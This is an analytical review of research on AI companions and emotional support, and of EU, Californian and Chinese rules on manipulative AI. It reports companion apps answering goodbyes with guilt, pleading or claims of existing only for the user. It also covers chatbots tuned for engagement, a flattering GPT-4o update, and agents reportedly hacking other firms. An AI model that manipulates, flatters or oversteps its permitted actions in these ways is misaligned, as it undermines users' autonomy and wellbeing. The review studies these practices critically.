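Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to judge replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. Each person saw a human reply beside one from GPT-4 and rated both for compassion from 1 to 5. Some human replies came from the best five of ten online workers, and others from five volunteers on a Toronto crisis line. The researchers used every AI reply they generated, so selection favoured the online workers over GPT-4.

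The table shows the two experiments in which some raters knew who had written each reply and others did not.

| Human writers | Raters knew the source | AI's lead in compassion (points) | Share of choices won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected online workers | No | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected online workers | Yes | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | No | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 0.38 | 62% |

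Telling raters who wrote each reply cut AI's lead in compassion by more than half but didn't reverse it. The lead was larger for replies about bad experiences than for replies about good ones. The crisis-line volunteers were easier to outperform than their training suggests, because they normally help people by telephone. Raters found their written replies no more compassionate than those of the online workers.

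*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, and in seven of them AI replies generally matched or beat those of physicians. In the best known, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. But the doctors had been answering strangers on an internet forum, and ChatGPT's answers were much longer.

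An AI label seems to reduce perceived empathy more than it reduces enjoyment of poems. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found the same advice less empathetic when they thought it came from AI (d = 0.27), about twice the effect on enjoyment of a poem. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an exception. Readers rated AI relationship advice above human advice whichever label it carried, but 31% of them failed a recall check, so many may not have noticed the label. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains the general pattern by suggesting that people judge a reply and its source separately.

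### Choosing whom to talk to

Most of those raters were onlookers. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed five-minute text chats in which 944 people described their own emotional experiences. Each person first said whether they would rather talk to AI or to a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one or the other and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, who received the same instruction as the AI to be supportive.

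People who had asked for AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human. Those who had asked for a human but got AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but rated the conversation about equally empathetic and enjoyable. The AI's messages scored as equally empathetic in both groups on an automated check, so the difference probably came from what people wanted or expected. But about two-thirds of participants had asked for AI, so its advantage still applied to most of them.

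Before the chat, people expected more emotional support from a human than from AI (d = 0.43), but they also expected a human to be more judgemental (d = 0.71). Much of AI's appeal may therefore lie in the absence of something unpleasant, whereas the superstimulus argument requires an exaggerated form of something pleasant.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) found that people choosing between a written message from a human and one from an AI more often chose the human, but rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose them. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about judgement in a live conversation than when receiving a single message. Either way, many people passed over the source whose replies were rated higher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI sympathy is irresistible.

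A short conversation with AI can change that choice. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70% of people who had just talked to AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared even among people who had originally wanted to talk to a human.

All these comparisons used strangers or professionals writing brief messages. None tested AI against a close friend who knows the person's history, which would be the natural stimulus in Mishra's argument.

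### The Chai experiment

Whatever a chatbot's sympathy is worth, a company can train it to hold people's attention. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early and unusually open attempt on the companion app Chai:

1. They took millions of chatbot replies from past conversations and recorded whether the user kept talking and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.
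2. They trained a small reward model to predict these reactions from the recent conversation.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

The team compared three reward models with an unassisted chatbot over thirty days, giving each to a separate group of new users. The table shows relative changes.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
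|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error for returning users was about 4.5 percentage points. If 10 in 100 users would have come back on day 30 anyway, about 13 would have come back with the best reward model. The abstract also mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but that figure doesn't come from this test.

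The replies that prolonged conversations most were different from those that brought the most people back. Users returned more when the system avoided replies they would have rejected, even though their conversations hardly got longer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better replies, since the underlying model, GPT-J, was small and often wrote poor ones. The researchers did not examine whether the selected replies were more emotional or ask users whether they were glad they had stayed.

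They also tried training on star ratings, the closest they had to a direct measure of approval. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. But 84% of ratings were four stars, so the model had little to learn from.

The experiment is old, and the paper still has placeholders where some figures belong, but it shows that a company could tune a companion for engagement cheaply, without paid raters. Companies still have an incentive to do so because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, retention targets reward further conversation even when the user would be better off talking less.

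### Replies to a goodbye

The moment when a user tries to leave is a good place to look for such tuning. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges and examined the reply. They describe these as real farewells in the abstract, but GPT-4o wrote the earlier messages and the researchers chose the goodbyes from a list.

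Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%. In three sets of real conversations with Flourish or other chatbots, users said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time, though they did so more often in long conversations.

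To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep talking. In a separate study, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the replies and rated how much they would want to stop using the app. The neutral reply in this second study was slightly colder than in the first.

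| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

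Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but people seldom stayed out of enjoyment. Anger helped explain the extra messages, and curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The hint kept people talking longest without making them more inclined to abandon the app. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but had no detectable effect on how much they expected to enjoy talking further. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would therefore see no reason to remove it.

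People who received the hint sent about sixteen times as many messages as those who received the neutral farewell, but they stayed only 82 seconds longer. The neutral farewell also closed the conversation, while the hint promised something further. A friendly question might have kept people talking too, but the researchers didn't test one.

The audit also does not establish that companies trained their chatbots to do this. The hint worked best but made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies, which would be surprising if the apps had optimised their farewells. Chai had published its work on engagement but had the lowest rate of the five. On some apps users write the characters, so a possessive character in a role-play may be following its script. Flourish does show that a companion can let people leave without this pressure.

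Mishra cites reports that Character.AI's characters shared supposed secrets or invented mental health troubles to create closeness. The company has also faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. It is also unclear here whether training for engagement produced the replies that users described, and the lawsuits alone don't show whether it did.

### Making a chatbot warmer in steps

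Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to Tinbergen's method. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, through humour, expressions of emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. They did this by changing the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text:

h′ = h + λv

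Here, h is the original activity, v is a direction associated with relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose. The five doses ran from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it intensely personal. In the main trial, each of the 2,028 people from the survey was assigned one dose and asked to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People found the chatbot most engaging, and grew most attached to it, at a moderate dose of about 0.5. The strongest dose put some of them off. The researchers compare this reaction to the unease that almost-human robots can cause, and a separate test suggests that less coherent writing did not cause it. This is evidence against a social superstimulus that keeps getting stronger as companies add warmth. But the dose changed several features at once, so one of them, such as attentiveness, might still have a stronger effect if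 increased alone. The trial also did not compare the chatbot with a human partner.

Current systems may be approaching the most attractive dose. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like the test model at a dose of 0.28, and relationship-seeking had been rising since 2023.

Adapting to each user mattered less than Mishra's argument suggests. Half the participants had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. They noticed that it remembered them, but found it no more engaging or likeable than the other half found theirs. Even without memory, the warmer chatbots seemed more personalised than the colder ones.

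### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a person can keep seeking an experience that gives them less and less pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happened with relationship-seeking chatbots. In the first session, people rated these chatbots 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the relationship-seeking chatbots lost appeal and partly because people grew to like the others.

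Attachment, by contrast, increased. Over the month, users of the warm chatbots reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew from week to week. They also showed more interest in seeking AI companionship in future, even though their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

On average, then, liking and wanting diverged modestly. The extra sadness arose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and some sadness at an ending is normal. Because the researchers had asked everyone to chat on a schedule, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have sought out the chatbot against their own wishes. Its one behavioural test was inconclusive. At the end, 44% of people took the time to say goodbye, with no significant overall difference between the warm and cold groups.

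The results for individuals need similar care. Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. Across the whole group, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both:

0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28

The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the worrying pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people.

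Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to offset this. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but the difference shrank over the month. The relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with people who chatted only once suggests that the political conversations helped slightly, rather than that the emotional ones did harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to those two groups.

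### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

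By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year or something else could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

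People used the engaging voice for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet they reported less dependence. The lower dependence comes from an analysis that adjusts for time spent. Because the voice itself increased that time, the adjustment may hide some of its effect.

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whom people wanted to talk to about personal matters. Participants could choose AI, a human, both or neither. In the group assigned personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share choosing a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much in the group assigned non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use. But the study measured stated preferences, and most people still wanted to talk to a human.

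### The case for companions

A chatbot can help someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, even if it isn't as good as a friend. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for several months. Many had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it, and one had given up on sessions that cost $200 each. Others had friends but didn't want to burden them. Participants valued immediate answers, the lack of judgement and help putting feelings into words.

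Many of the 18 participants had started with work or study tasks and gradually moved on to personal problems. Some described becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of a story, but continued because they had no better option. All 18 already used chatbots at least once a week when they joined, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried one and gave up.

Experiments offer some support for short-term benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which they found that companions can reduce loneliness by making people feel heard. In one study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. These results fit the brief lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured and don't contradict their finding of no lasting benefit after a month.

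The month-long trials may also have missed benefits for the people most likely to need them. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample representative of British adults, many of whom presumably had other people to talk to. A better test would recruit isolated people, or people waiting for therapy, and give a companion to a randomly chosen group of them. It would also need to follow participants after the companion was taken away, to see whether those who had used one had become more or less likely to turn to other people.

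## Laws and company policies against manipulative AI

Lawmakers have begun to restrict how companion apps and other AI systems may influence people. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, the broadest attempt, bans some manipulative and exploitative systems. The ban applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, and few experiments on emotional or persuasive AI have measured harm. California and China have written narrower rules for companion chatbots, and some AI companies set their own limits.

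### What Article 5 bans

The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies when four conditions hold together:

1. A company or person puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for use or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
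4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but it need not impair the ability to make an informed decision.

The Act leaves several of these terms undefined. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025, describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. A technique can qualify even if the person notices the influence but can't resist it, which matters for flattery and pleading because they are done openly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI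 Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones.

Intent is hard to prove, but the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act don't require it. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions. A court might still require intent, since the Act uses the word "purposefully". The Commission says its guidelines are non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

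Some people object that emotion is part of legitimate speech. The guidelines accept this and allow persuasion that appeals to both reason and emotion, provided it is open about its aims and gives accurate information. The chatbots that collected petition signatures while hiding their purpose would fail that standard, but they would probably still be legal because signing a petition seldom harms anyone. The harm condition therefore leaves much emotional speech legal, along with some manipulation.

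### An advertisement tuned on clicks

Meta trained AdLlama to write advertising text that people click on. That goal is neither subliminal nor deceptive, and the Act's preamble says that common and legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A model trained this way could still meet the Act's condition on techniques if it learned to make false claims because they attract clicks.

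Distorted behaviour is harder to show. Suppose that a share p of people act in some way when a system uses a technique, and a share q do so without it. If the technique never discourages anyone, the share of those actions that it caused is

(p − q)/p

AdLlama's click rate was about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for a model that had not been trained on clicks, so the training caused about 6% of AdLlama's clicks. Nobody can tell which clicks those were, but the Commission doesn't require authorities to identify the people affected. They can consider whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group. A higher click rate doesn't show this, because clearer offers could have raised it without impairing anyone's judgement.

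Whether the clicks do significant harm depends on what is for sale. The number of people affected counts, but the effect on each must also be significant, so a system that cost each of ten million people a few pence would probably not be banned. The Commission's example of a banned advertisement is one that offers predatory financial products to desperate people in low-income postcodes. A system tuned on clicks might find such people without being told to. Under the guidelines, unintended bias against poorer people isn't automatically exploitation, but it may be if a company knows about the unlawful discrimination and the likely harm and does nothing.

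Consumer law is easier to apply because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A misleading or aggressive practice can breach the directive if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase.

### A companion that pleads with a departing user

An AI companion that claims to exist only for the user, or makes them feel guilty for leaving, probably meets the condition on techniques. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such replies kept people talking, but it is less clear that the replies impaired anyone's ability to decide. Most people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave, so they seem to have still been able to decide for themselves.

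The harm in that experiment was small. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. The Commission considers short-lived, reversible effects less significant unless they happen often. If the reply kept someone 82 seconds longer every day, that would add up to about eight hours a year, but nobody has tested whether it would keep working.

Two of the Commission's examples show that whether the ban covers an AI companion depends largely on the harm it is likely to cause. One, an example of psychological harm, is a companion that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. The other, which falls outside the ban, is a human-like companion that increases engagement but is not likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The two could look the same in their first week. In the month-long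 trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment, but that is far from proof of significant harm.

Whether a system is prohibited could depend on the user's age. For children, the Commission's guidelines specifically mention systems that simulate emotion, foster unhealthy attachment and manipulate how long the child uses them. Lonely adults get less protection because the Commission excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), on the grounds that anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

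### A flattering assistant

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, resembles the Commission's example of manipulation learned from human feedback. OpenAI hadn't intended the flattery, so a regulator would have to decide whether it was incidental and whether the company had taken appropriate precautions. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI would now find it harder to call a similar failure unforeseeable.

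The evidence of changed behaviour is better here than for the advertisement. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 50% of people neither apologised nor admitted fault after a chatbot expressed approval, compared with 25% after it expressed disapproval. By the same formula, approval accounted for half of those failures to apologise, but its effect compared with no advice is unknown.

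A lost friendship may not count as significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, so a regulator would probably have to show a serious effect on someone's mental health. The case would be much stronger if an assistant endorsed a user's plan to stop taking essential medicine and the user then became ill.

The Act exempts research before release but not testing in real-world conditions, so companies can't avoid the ban by calling a live trial "research".

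### Enforcement and new bans

The ban already applied when OpenAI released its flattering update, but nobody could yet enforce it. Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including many companion apps that run on another company's model.

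Many countries were slow to prepare. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The first major test of enforcement concerns hacking rather than manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

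In May 2026 the European Commission published its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. The Commission concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful dark patterns (interfaces that trick or pressure users) and addictive designs, and may cover harmful AI companions. It promised to monitor all three, but acknowledged that there was little practical experience with the bans.

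The review did find a gap for sexual deepfakes, which can do great harm but don't manipulate the people they depict into doing anything. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the new text. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the system's safeguards are inadequate. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms, the same as for manipulation.

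The new bans depend on what a system produces, so a regulator doesn't have to prove a distorted decision or significant harm. Lawmakers could ban guilt-inducing replies to a user's goodbye in the same way. An inspector could then test an app by saying goodbye to it, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

The EU may move in that direction through consumer law. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would turn the rules on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas on manipulative interfaces and addictive design but question its scope and coherence. The Parliament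 and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets duties for companies that operate companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China went further in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like interactive AI.

| Subject | California's SB 243 | China's draft of December 2025 |
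|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | If a reasonable person could think it human, and always for known minors | Always, with further reminders for users who seem dependent |
| Breaks | A reminder at least every three hours for known minors | A reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Leaving | No specific rule | Exit must be easy, and the service must stop when the user asks |
| Emotional dependence | No specific rule | The company must assess it and intervene |
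| Suicide risk | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A person must take over the conversation |

California's law imposes duties that are narrow but easy to check. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill also addressed rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The final law therefore wouldn't stop a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult user who tries to end a conversation.

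The Chinese draft addressed pleading directly by requiring the service to stop when the user asks. It also prohibited emotional manipulation and told companies not to make dependence a design goal. These broader rules leave more to the regulator's judgement. Detecting dependence would require companies to analyse users' emotions, which would reduce users' privacy and produce information that a less scrupulous company could exploit.

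The most common remedy is disclosure, which the EU has required for chatbots since August 2026. Disclosure can stop a chatbot from passing as a human, but people who open a companion app usually know they are talking to AI. Labelling AI-written policy messages also did not make them significantly less persuasive. The European Commission accepts that some deceptive techniques may distort behaviour despite a notice.

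### Company thresholds

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, though most risk management remains voluntary. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the company's threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result. The company then considers stronger safeguards.

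In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It reserved the tracked categories for risks of severe harm that are, among other things, measurable and either immediate or irreversible. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

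That approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up slowly across many users. OpenAI began releasing its flattering GPT-4o update nine days after the change. The old category might not have caught the flattery either, because it covered how well a model could change people's minds, not how readily it agreed with them. Flattery that harms many people slightly could also fall below DeepMind's threshold.

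The European Commission lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced AI models must now address under European law. The AI Office can enforce that duty even if a company does not track the risk in its own framework.

### What the human evaluations measure

Recent experiments with people test only some of the conditions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics, which relates to the condition on technique, and measured changes in beliefs and choices, which relates to the condition on distorted behaviour. A company needs both measures because the number of tactics doesn't reliably predict changes in beliefs and choices.

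Sabour and colleagues came closer to measuring harm because they recorded how often people chose an option that was worse for them. The stakes in all three studies, including the farewell experiment, were low enough for ethical research, so none could show the kind of significant harm the Act requires.

Evidence of serious harm will therefore have to come mostly from complaints, medical records and companies' own data. Companies already compare versions of their chatbots on randomly chosen users, and could follow those users for months to see whether one version left more of them dependent or unwell. Regulators would need access to the results, including those from versions the companies decided not to release.
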